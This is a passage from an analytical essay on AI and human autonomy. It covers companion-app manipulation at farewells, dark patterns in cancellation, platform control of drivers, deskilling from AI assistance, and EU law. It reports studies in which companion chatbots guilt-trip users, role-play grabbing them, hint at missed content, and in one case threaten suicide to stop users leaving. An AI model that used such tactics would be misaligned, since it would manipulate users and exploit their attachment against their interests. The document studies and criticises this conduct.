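| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint that the user will miss something | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Role-played restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Questions that press for an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
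| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claim that leaving will hurt the companion | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Carrying on as if there had been no goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to 107%, so some replies must have used more than one tactic.

A prominent "End Conversation" button appeared after every reply, including the one in which the companion grabbed the participant's arm and refused to let go. Participants kept every option and could leave with a couple of clicks, so even the "restraint" reply did not constrain them. The experiment therefore isolates the replies' effect on participants' minds.

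The reply hinting that there was one more thing to say made people curious. They now expected to gain something by staying, which is a change in *B*. Some of the other replies made people angry enough to write back, but anger didn't explain why they stayed longer. Guilt explained none of the effects, perhaps because participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed either.

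A goodbye is useful evidence because it shows what someone wanted just before the influence began. Most persuasion experiments have no baseline as clear. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued, and found that people repeated their intention to leave in about three-quarters of them and replied politely in 43%. One participant, when the chatbot tried to restrain them, offered to come back "after 8:00 pm". These people were still trying to leave, so they probably hadn't changed their minds. The evidence is weaker for the hint, because everyone who kept talking after it expressed curiosity, and some may have been glad they stayed. The researchers had also told participants to send the goodbye.

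An extra minute is a small harm at most, but the most effective tactic, the hint, was also the one users minded least. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 74 out of 100 after the role-played restraint, 46 after a neutral reply and 43 after the hint. A company concerned only with losing customers would therefore remove the role-played restraint and keep the hint.

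People in long relationships with a companion may find leaving much harder. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) reports a diary and interview study of 16 young adults who had romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and begged for their love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship, which is much stronger pressure than a hint about a selfie. A study of 16 people can't show how common such behavior is.

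When a human partner threatens suicide, leaving may have terrible consequences, so the threat can be a constraint as well as an attempt to cause guilt. Leaving a chatbot that makes the same threat has no such consequences. Correct information would help a user who takes the threat literally, because they have a false belief about what would happen if they left. It probably wouldn't help a user who doesn't believe the threat but still feels guilty. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) observes that chatbots that simulate investment in a relationship can exploit attachment and guilt. Someone who already depends emotionally on a companion chatbot would also lose something they value by leaving, even if all its messages were honest.

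### Cancelling and deleting

Ending a conversation takes a moment, but leaving an app for good may involve cancelling a subscription, giving up credit and turning off notifications. Companies can make these steps harder, as well as trying to talk people out of leaving. Designers call an interface a "dark pattern" if it benefits the company at the user's expense. *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (2021) reports a division of dark patterns into those that modify the "decision space" and those that manipulate the flow of information. This is close to the distinction between constraint and manipulation.

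In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) used that division to examine five companion apps in November 2025. They followed a script from signing up to cancelling a paid subscription and recorded every dark pattern they noticed. They counted 87 that involved information and 100 that involved the available choices.

Only 29 of the 100 choice-related patterns involved choices that were missing or restricted. Another 53 presented choices unequally, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". Both buttons work, and pressing the small one takes hardly any more effort, so the design mainly affects what users notice. The remaining 18 were distractions. Counting all 100 as lost options would overstate the number by a factor of about three.

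Four of the apps made it unclear how to unsubscribe. One reviewer of Linky complained that "you can't cancel subscriptions". If cancellation was possible, the reviewer had a false belief about the available options, and the company kept the money just as if it had removed the option. Finding the right page also takes effort, even for someone who knows it exists. To turn off Linky's notifications, which could arrive dozens of times a day, users had to change at least four settings on two screens. All five apps also sold their own virtual currency, so people who left could lose whatever they had not spent.

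When Rauh and colleagues sent each companion app one message saying they were going to unsubscribe and delete it, most of the replies expressed sadness or asked for an explanation. Nomi's reply included "I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". One message per app is too few to measure how often this happens, but the replies illustrate how a user trying to leave could face an obstacle and an emotional appeal at the same time.

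An experiment could separate the two. Suppose a company randomly divides 4,000 people who want to cancel into four equal groups. The table gives invented figures for how many in each group succeed.

| | Neutral farewell | Farewell that causes guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cancellation | 900 | 750 |
| Obstructed cancellation | 700 | 500 |

The obstacle alone keeps 200 more people from leaving, and the guilt alone keeps 150. Together they keep 400, which is 50 more than the sum. These 50 might have ignored the companion's sadness if they could have left with one click, and might have found the cancellation page if nobody had made them feel guilty. It took both harms to keep them, so it makes no sense to ask which one they suffered.

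The company can still repair the harms separately. If it removes only the obstacle from the worst version, 250 more people leave, and if it removes only the guilt, 200 more do. Either change is worth making, but neither alone brings the number back to 900. Tools that protect users from outside the app have the same limit. *AI Watchdog* (2026) presents one that uses a language model to detect manipulative messages in conversations with AI. It might well help someone recognise a guilt trip, but it doesn't make a subscription easier to cancel.

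### Drivers who depend on an algorithm

People who drive or deliver for a platform can lose their income if they leave. The platform's app may suggest where to work, decide who gets each job and set the pay. Uber's demand maps misled drivers, as Susser and colleagues complained, but the company's control over jobs and pay can limit drivers even when it tells them nothing false.

In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and Datta (2025) worked with drivers and trade union organisers to study 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the United Kingdom. They compared the drivers' work before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm varies fares and pay from trip to trip. Afterwards, Uber took a larger share, and drivers earned less and spent more time waiting for jobs. Pay and job allocation also became harder to predict.

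A comparison over time can't prove that the pricing system caused all of this, since demand and the number of drivers may have changed too. Drivers who work with a union to collect their data may also differ from other drivers. Still, the findings are based on actual pay for a large number of trips, which is much stronger evidence than drivers' general impressions.

Low pay and unpredictable pay are different problems. Suppose a driver earns £20 an hour every evening with Uber and could earn £18 elsewhere. If Uber cut her pay to £16, she would know what both jobs paid and would take the other one. The cut is a constraint because it leaves her £2 an hour worse off, and no information could change that.

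Suppose instead that half her evenings pay £28 an hour and the other half £12, and she can't tell in advance which ones will pay more. The average is still £20, so she drives every evening. If she knew which evenings would be good, she would drive only on those and work elsewhere on the rest, for an average of £23. Her ignorance costs her £3 an hour, even though her options are the same. This would be manipulation if the platform deliberately used her uncertainty to keep her driving, for example by sending her misleading forecasts, but unpredictable pay alone doesn't make it manipulation.

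Binns and colleagues found that pay had become both lower and less predictable, so the drivers they studied would need both a minimum rate and reliable forecasts. The minimum rate would raise pay on bad evenings, and the forecasts would help drivers plan. Forecasts would help less if every driver had them, because drivers would crowd into the good evenings and compete for the same passengers.

The platform's power also changes what a suggestion means. Suppose the app recommends that the driver go to the city centre, but she would rather stay near home. She may worry that the algorithm will offer her fewer jobs if she ignores the advice. She is like the patient who took a drug because he was afraid of upsetting his doctor, except that she can't see how the platform allocates jobs. The suggestion works as a threat if the algorithm does penalise her for ignoring it, but fear of a penalty can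 make her comply even if there is none.

An auditor with access to the platform's records could find out whether ignoring suggestions affects later job offers by comparing similar drivers who had followed and ignored the same suggestions. If there was no difference, the platform could reassure drivers by publishing the result and continuing to treat both groups alike. If there was a difference, publishing it would only confirm that drivers had been right to obey, and the platform would have to change how it allocates jobs.

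## Loss of skill and dependence on AI

When people depend on AI to do their thinking, they can lose the ability to do it themselves, which researchers call deskilling. Drivers who depend on an app for their income, by contrast, may still know how to find passengers without it. One example of deskilling is the man who let an assistant manage his money for so long that he could no longer make a budget, even though nobody lied to him and he was free to take the job back at any time.

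### Where competence belongs

Prunkl originally listed loss of competence under agency. On that view, the man's problem is that he can no longer carry out a decision to manage his own money. An investigator would find out what he can do without the assistant. Hiring a human adviser might solve the problem, since the adviser could carry out his wishes.

Prunkl's 2024 version treats competence, like authenticity, as an internal condition. Under this version, an investigator would ask whether the man can judge if a budget suits him. Giving him an adviser would be a poor remedy, because he could judge the adviser's work no better than the assistant's. He would have to relearn how to budget.

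Bengio and colleagues treat competence as a support for both authenticity and agency, a view that fits the man's case best. Suppose he values his time at £10 an hour and at first needed two hours a month to make a budget without the assistant. He would have dropped it if it had cost more than £20 a month. After five years, the same work would take him eight hours, so he will now pay up to £80 a month. The company has removed no option, but the cost *c* of managing without the assistant has risen by £60 a month, so the company can charge more for it.

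He is also less likely to notice if the assistant steers him towards a poor savings account, so his beliefs *B* are easier to distort. Christman's reflection test becomes less reliable too, since the user might endorse a budget only because he doesn't understand it. Losing the skill leaves him more exposed to both manipulation and constraint, though the loss itself is neither.

### Which lost skills matter

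Calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, but hardly anyone regards this as a loss of autonomy. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) offers a way to tell which losses of skill are more serious. It examines domain-specific autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own actions within one field of skill, such as medicine or finance. This kind of autonomy requires competence in the field and values about the work that are the person's own.

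A programmer who relies on an AI coding assistant may get worse at writing code by hand. But if she builds better software with its help, she may still have more control over what she set out to achieve. Buijsman and colleagues worry much more about people losing the ability to make decisions or control over their values.

A skilled person also has to know when to trust a tool. Radiologists learn to notice when a patient breathes during an MRI scan, and they pause the scan because the image will be inaccurate. AI systems usually give no comparable sign, so a wrong answer can look like a right one. Even an expert who has kept their skills may then fail to use them when they are needed.

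People who rely on a system may also absorb its biases. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI system. After the researchers took the system away, these people still made more errors than other participants. In another experiment, by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about social media with an assistant that was biased for or against it, and their own opinions moved towards the assistant's. Only 10% of participants detected the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it didn't. Buijsman and colleagues think such changes are harder to repair than a lost skill, because people who don't know that their values have shifted have no reason to question them.

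### Doctors working without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The software ran only on some days, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The study compared these examinations with ones from the three months before the software arrived.

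Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 patients. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, though Bengio and colleagues call this a drop of about 6%. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. With so few patients, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere between 1.6 and 10.5 points.

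It is much less certain that AI caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops, which would tend to happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

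Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing doctors who used it with unaided doctors whom it had already made worse. But healthier patients in the second period could also explain the figures.

If the doctors did get worse, they may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. A doctor used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less carefully when no marks appear. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using this kind of software. A hospital could find out which it was by turning the software off for several months, since attention might recover after a few weeks but a lost skill would need retraining.

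In a letter with the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), including Buijsman, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors who put less effort into spotting growths can put more into other parts of the examination, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when AI is absent or wrong. In reply to this and other letters, three of the study's researchers described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

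Whether reallocation helps patients depends partly on how often the software is available. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 32% of patients with AI, while their unaided detection rate stayed at 22.4%. The hospital would then exceed its original detection rate of 28.4% if doctors used AI in more than 62.5% of examinations. Patients could benefit overall even though their doctors had become more dependent on the software.

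### Accepting wrong suggestions

Automation bias can appear the first time someone uses a system, before any skill has had time to fade. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people extracted greenhouse gas emissions figures from ten tables in company reports. The researchers deliberately put errors into some of the suggested answers. According to Bengio and colleagues, participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably.

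These results could have at least two causes. People who like AI may have held mistaken beliefs about the system and trusted its suggestions too much. But participants earned only £1.95 for the task, and some may have noticed an error and decided that it wasn't worth fixing. Paying a bonus for accuracy would help separate these explanations. If the bonus removed most of the errors, participants were already able to judge the suggestions, and an employer could solve the problem by giving people more time or holding them responsible for mistakes. The researchers also measured attitudes to AI rather than assigning them, so enthusiasts may have differed from sceptics in other ways, such as how carefully they worked.

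The evidence on critical thinking in general is weaker. In a survey of 666 people by Gerlich, which Bengio and colleagues summarise, those who used AI tools more heavily gave themselves lower scores for habits connected with critical thinking. Cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to something or someone else, seemed to explain the link. However, the survey relied on self-reports and could not establish whether the heavier AI use or the weaker habits came first, since people who already dislike thinking hard may use AI more.

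### Practice and persistence

Randomised experiments published since February 2026 give better evidence of cause and effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved people's results while they had it, but afterwards, without it, they did significantly worse and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that AI leads people to expect immediate answers, so they miss the experience of working through a difficulty.

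Giving up is an important result because people usually have to persist to learn, but it isn't quite the same as losing a skill. Someone who has just lost a convenient tool may stop trying at a task that doesn't matter to them but still work hard on one that does, such as their tax return.

Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help. They varied the cost of each request, and people asked more often when it was lower. Those who asked for help did worse once it was no longer available, and people who put more effort into solving the puzzles themselves improved more. Participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been different from the start. Wu and colleagues tried to account for this by estimating each person's initial ability separately from later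 changes.

They also found that people did worse without AI than their results with it had indicated. A teacher who marks only AI-assisted homework could therefore easily overestimate a student. Buijsman and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an AI tool helped students write good comments on each other's work. When the tool was gone, their comments became shorter and more generic. The students may not have lost any skill, but they had apparently not gained the skill their assisted work suggested.

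### Emotional dependence

Competence includes self-control, which strong attachment to a chatbot could weaken. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Bengio and colleagues, who report these figures, put the number of weekly users at around 700 million, so 0.15% would be about a million people.

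Attachment alone doesn't show that a user has lost competence. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "emotional dependence" for a more serious condition that involves craving, unhealthy submission and patterns such as self-deception. OpenAI's figures can't show how many of the million people meet that description, or whether they could stop if they wanted to. Some users find it hard to stop. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study of the companion app Replika in which users said they could no longer go for a walk without it.

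Studies of companion apps have found mixed effects. In some, heavy users were lonelier and had less contact with other people, while in others chatbots reduced loneliness or had no measurable effect on dependence. A link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show that the app caused the loneliness, because lonely people may turn to companions more often. Bengio and colleagues note that people who are already vulnerable tend to use AI more.

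A Replika user who can't go out alone may know exactly what the app is and be free to delete it. If she wants to use it less and repeatedly fails, she has lost some self-control, and so some autonomy, in that part of her life. If she is content with the attachment, it is harder to say why it should count against her autonomy when a close friendship would not. It then matters how the app behaves. If it answers every goodbye with a guilt trip, the company has helped create her need for it, and she might well reject the attachment if she saw how it had developed.

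### When people can no longer refuse to delegate

Prunkl argued that Sarah kept her autonomy when she let John choose her groceries because she asked him voluntarily and understood the arrangement. People who delegate to AI may understand the arrangement less well. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared people's predictions about using AI with the time and effort that 1,001 others needed for the same kinds of task, either alone or with GPT-4o. People overestimated how much AI would help with simple tasks. They may therefore give up practice without getting the savings they expected.

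Sarah could also do her own shopping the following week. The man who can't make a budget agreed to delegate as freely as she did, but he can no longer easily change his mind. To judge whether he is autonomous now, one would have to ask whether he could still take the task back, or at least give it to someone else he could judge, because his consent five years ago doesn't settle the matter.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines this loss of skill happening to everyone. As AI systems get better at making decisions, people delegate more of them, until anyone who decides for themselves gets a worse result. Institutions come to prefer the AI's decisions, and human skills decline further. Krook assumes throughout that the AI acts in people's best interests. He compares the outcome to a conservatorship, a legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for someone who can't decide in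 their own interests.

Krook also holds that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy, which seems too strong. Most patients are glad to let a doctor choose the dose of a drug, and following better advice doesn't necessarily make them less autonomous if they can still set their own goals and refuse the advice. The argument is more persuasive when applied to institutions, because they can punish people for refusing.

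Some American doctors may already face this problem. NarxCare is a system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioid painkillers might be addicted. Buijsman and colleagues report that doctors who prescribe more than it advises risk being labelled overprescribers, losing their licence and even being prosecuted. NarxCare can count painkillers that a patient bought for a pet as evidence of addiction. A doctor might know that it had made this mistake and still follow its advice out of fear. Retraining would not help, because her judgement is intact. She needs protection from punishment when she has good reasons to disagree with the system.

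In Krook's imagined future, removing a penalty would not be enough to restore the choice to refuse, because refusing would put people at a disadvantage even if everyone allowed it. We would then have to judge the dependence mainly by Prunkl's standard, that it should be legitimate and morally defensible. Dependence on a system would be easier to defend if people could switch to another provider and still decide what they wanted the system to achieve.

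### Ways to preserve skill and judgement

Buijsman and colleagues advise employers to give people and AI separate tasks where possible, instead of asking people to correct the AI's work. They cite a study in which the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23% when a language model wrote the first draft. A Swedish study of breast cancer screening tested a better arrangement, in which one radiologist and an AI system examined each set of images independently, and a woman went for further tests if either found something suspicious. This detected cancer more reliably and saved work, and the radiologist still practised on every case. But screening normally uses two radiologists, so fewer people in a hospital would get that practice.

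People and AI can't always work separately. For shared tasks such as coding, Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, much as pilots must keep up their skills. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend the same for doctors. Such practice may not be enough, because the Polish doctors were already doing 47% of their examinations without AI when their results got worse. Either the drop had a cause other than deskilling, or even this much practice didn't prevent it.

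Warnings could help people decide when to check an AI system's answer. A program could alert its user when a case is very different from its training data, and NarxCare could flag prescriptions that came from a vet. Buijsman and colleagues expect such warnings to work better than current methods of explaining an AI system's answers, which have done little to help people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. They acknowledge that researchers have yet to test this.

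To protect people's values, they propose "positive friction", small obstacles that make users stop and think. They also want systems that adapt to each user's values, so that users' values don't drift towards the system's. But an adaptive system could easily become flattering and confirm whatever its user already believes.

Bengio and colleagues point out that people often delegate to AI because it is convenient, so they may resent friction that slows them down. It also matters where the friction is added, since the participants who extracted emissions figures corrected fewer errors when correcting took more effort. A hospital might ask doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, but it should let them reject the AI's answer with a single click.

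## How laws and company safety policies treat each kind of harm

Once the borrower learned the truth about loan A, she could take it, but learning why a scoring system had withdrawn it would not have brought it back. If this difference holds generally, laws against manipulation and laws against constraint should offer different remedies. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is a good test because it covers both harms. It bans a short list of practices and imposes duties on builders and users of "high-risk" systems, such as software for credit scoring or hiring.

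### What the ban on manipulation requires

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act bans harmful manipulation and deception. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding on courts, break the ban into four conditions. An authority has to establish all of them:

1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
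2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm.

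The Commission interprets "techniques" broadly, and so takes a side in two of the philosophers' disputes, over whether manipulation must be hidden and whether it must be intended. The ban covers attempts at influence that people notice but can't resist, so a chatbot that wore someone down as openly as Janice's father did could qualify. It also covers unintended manipulation, which a system may learn from its training data or because human raters rewarded it, as seems to have happened with flattery. However, the Commission excludes manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

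The condition about distorted behaviour draws on consumer law. An authority only has to prove that the technique is likely to distort the behaviour of an average member of the group it targets, not that it changed a particular person's mind. If the manipulation is highly personalised, the authority can consider its likely effect on a specific individual instead.

Honest advice, such as a warning about a loan's hidden charge, also leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, but the ban does not cover it because it improves their ability to make an informed decision. The ban is harder to apply to the assistant that told the borrower nothing false but kept mentioning monthly repayments until she cared about little else. The Commission counts exploiting cognitive biases as a manipulative technique, but an authority would still have to show that someone who knew all the facts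 could not make an informed decision.

Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. It says one purpose of the ban is to protect individual autonomy, but does not list lost autonomy as a harm. In one of its examples, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking falls outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. Susser and colleagues would probably still object to the chatbot if users didn't know about the techniques, just as they objected to the friends who secretly steered someone away from drinking.

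Akbulut and colleagues criticise definitions that depend mainly on outcomes. They recommend testing for manipulative behaviour as well as outcomes, because a company can observe a model's behaviour before release much more reliably than it can predict the effects on users. They also point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

Suppose a shopping assistant deceives two million people into overpaying by €20 each, or €40 million in total. The Commission considers the number of victims relevant, but it also writes that the effects on individuals must be "material and significant in each case". A €20 loss hardly meets that standard, so this assistant would be harder to ban than one that tricked a single pensioner out of her savings.

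A high threshold makes sense because companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly for the same reason. Without the threshold, the ban might apply to a music service that guesses its listeners' moods. Limiting the heaviest fines to serious harm is reasonable if other laws deal with less serious harm.

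### Exploiting people's vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people made vulnerable by their age, a disability or a particular social or economic position. An authority must again show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but does not have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission reasons that people in these groups are already less able to protect themselves. One of its examples is an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans, which closely resembles a case that Susser and colleagues imagined.

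Temporary unemployment and heavy debt can count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness does not, because anyone may experience it. An authority acting against a companion app for exploiting lonely adults would therefore normally have to use Article 5(1)(a).

In *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), Xu, Ji and colleagues argue that no list of vulnerable groups can be complete, because a person can become vulnerable within months, after a divorce or the loss of a job. Group membership is also a poor guide to what a chatbot is doing to someone, because the harm often builds up over many conversations that each seem kind. Xu and colleagues would base protection on the user's situation, including what the user says and whether the chatbot is replacing the people in their life.

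This would protect lonely adults better than the AI Act does. But a court can check someone's age much more easily than the direction of a relationship, and a company would have to analyse intimate conversations to find the users who need protection. A less scrupulous company could use the same analysis to exploit them. Xu and colleagues accept that age should still count, since the risks to children may never show up in what they say.

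Some of the Commission's examples of exploitation are closer to constraint. In one, insurers use AI to charge poorer customers more for the same cover. This raises the cost *c*, but the customers may fully understand the price. In another, a care robot forces an older person to do things against their will. The ban can cover such cases only if the authority stretches the term "distorted behaviour" to include a response to pressure or a high price.

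By contrast, the Commission does not automatically treat accidental bias against poor people as exploitation. But it may if a company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates and is likely to cause significant harm, and doesn't correct it.

### Bans and duties that protect options

Other bans in Article 5 don't require interference with how people think. The ban on social scoring applies when an AI system evaluates people over time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to bad treatment. It covers this treatment only if it takes place in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate. In one of the Commission's examples, a city withdraws benefits from residents partly because they returned library books late.

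This ban is easier to apply than the ban on manipulation in two respects. First, it covers "unfavourable" treatment even without any particular damage, so someone selected for an extra fraud inspection because of their score may already be protected. Second, when an authority investigates, the companies or public bodies responsible have to show that the scoring is legitimate.

Still, the social scoring ban would probably not help the borrower whose score fell to 590 because of a stranger's debt. Debts are relevant to a loan, and the Commission generally exempts scoring that has a legitimate purpose and complies with other laws. Her case belongs under the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, along with sorting job applications and marking exams.

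Those responsible for high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check data quality, document how the systems work and arrange human oversight. These duties apply whatever an applicant believes. They should make unfounded loan refusals less common, though they don't entitle anyone to a loan.

The Act's bans on biometric systems are narrow. It restricts police use of real-time face recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for certain victims. Angela Lipps went to jail after investigators searched for a face from an existing photograph, so this ban would not have protected her even in Europe. A separate ban on building databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet might apply to the software's maker, depending on where it got its pictures. The high-risk rules will also forbid police to make a decision that harms someone based solely on a face match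 made after the event. Detroit has a similar rule and also addresses the weak photo line-ups that can follow a match.

These protections take effect later than planned because, in July 2026, the EU postponed many of the AI Act's duties through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

| Date | What starts to apply | Harm it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
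| February 2, 2025 | Bans on manipulation and exploitation | Manipulation |
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on social scoring and some biometric uses | Constraint |
| August 2, 2026 | Duty to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI | Manipulation |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for credit, hiring, education and public services | Constraint |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices | Physical danger |

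According to Orrick, a system that is on the market before the December 2027 deadline will be subject to the new duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that buys a scoring program in November 2027 could therefore keep using it outside these rules. The deadline was delayed because technical standards were not ready, but the delay leaves people who lose opportunities now without the protection of these rules.

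### The right to an explanation

Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation when an organisation uses a listed high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them, and they believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right matters especially when the decision has closed an option to them. The text, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

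It is uncertain when people can start using this right. Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because the amended timetable in Article 113 does not postpone it. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a credit-scoring program as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

An explanation gives people information, but the harm it is meant to remedy is a constraint. It may be enough for the borrower who was mistakenly linked to a stranger's debt, because she can prove the mistake and apply again. Another applicant might learn that the bank refused him because of an irrelevant criterion. He would understand the decision better, but he still wouldn't get a loan unless he could make the bank reconsider. People therefore need a right to challenge the decision as well as a right to an explanation.

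### Consent as an alternative to proof of harm

Since December 2, 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the provision, which requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. Authorities do not have to prove significant harm to the person in the image.

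By requiring consent, legislators can protect people's authority over their own lives without asking whether they suffered some further injury. A ban on manipulation would be harder to write this way, because companies can ask before making an intimate picture of someone, but nobody consents separately to every advertisement or piece of advice. A narrower rule might work, such as requiring consent before an app uses a person's emotional state to sell them something.

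### Enforcement so far

National authorities enforce most of the bans in Article 5, and anyone can complain to them. The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office would usually oversee a chatbot from a major AI developer, while a national authority would oversee a small companion app built on another company's model.

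In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that it first requested information from more than 30 companies on September 1. The requests concerned safety, security and copyright, so they did not test the ban on manipulation. The Commission's capacity is also limited, as its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff that summer, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

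### Consumer, platform and data protection law

Older EU laws cover many cases that the AI Act leaves out. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 comes closest to distinguishing the two harms. A *misleading* practice gives consumers false information, leaves out something important or presents facts deceptively. An *aggressive* practice uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to impair consumers' freedom of choice. One factor in judging a practice aggressive is whether the trader puts unreasonable barriers in the way of someone who wants to end a contract.

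As the European Commission notes, consumer law has no threshold of significant harm. It could therefore cover the shopping assistant that took €20 from each of two million people. But it protects only consumers in their dealings with businesses. A voter whom a chatbot manipulates for a political campaign would have to rely on other laws.

The directive's categories of misleading and aggressive practices don't match manipulation and constraint exactly, because undue influence can distort someone's judgement as well as burden their options. But the categories can still guide an authority's investigation. It would compare what customers heard with the truth if a practice was misleading, and would also look at the pressure on them and how hard it was to leave if the practice was aggressive.

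Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, a law on online intermediaries, forbids online platforms to design their sites in ways that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to decide freely. It mentions making a service harder to cancel than to join, which is a constraint, and giving some choices more prominence, which mainly affects attention. But the article doesn't apply to practices that the consumer directive or data protection law already covers. It also applies only to platforms, meaning services that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. A chatbot that talks to each user privately may not count as one.

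The same Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling, so users get an alternative to the existing feed as well as an explanation of it. This may do little for someone like the nurse, who had no reason to suspect that the jobs site was hiding management posts from her.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is better suited to refused loans. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely *solely* on automated processing and have a legal or similarly serious effect on someone. Even where the law allows such a decision, the person can usually demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

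In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this protection harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise, neither might have had to answer for the decision, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency could deny having decided anything.

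The court added a stronger right to information in 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula alone was not enough. European borrowers therefore already have some of the rights set out in Article 86, though Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human plays a real part.

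### Platform workers

A separate law, the Platform Work Directive, covers drivers and couriers. EU countries had to put it into national law by December 2, 2026. It addresses problems like those of the British Uber drivers whom Binns and colleagues studied, but it does not protect those drivers.

Platforms must tell workers what kinds of decisions their automated systems make and which factors matter most. A driver who fears a penalty for ignoring the app's suggestions could find out whether refusals affect the system's decisions. If they do, she also needs protection from the penalty.

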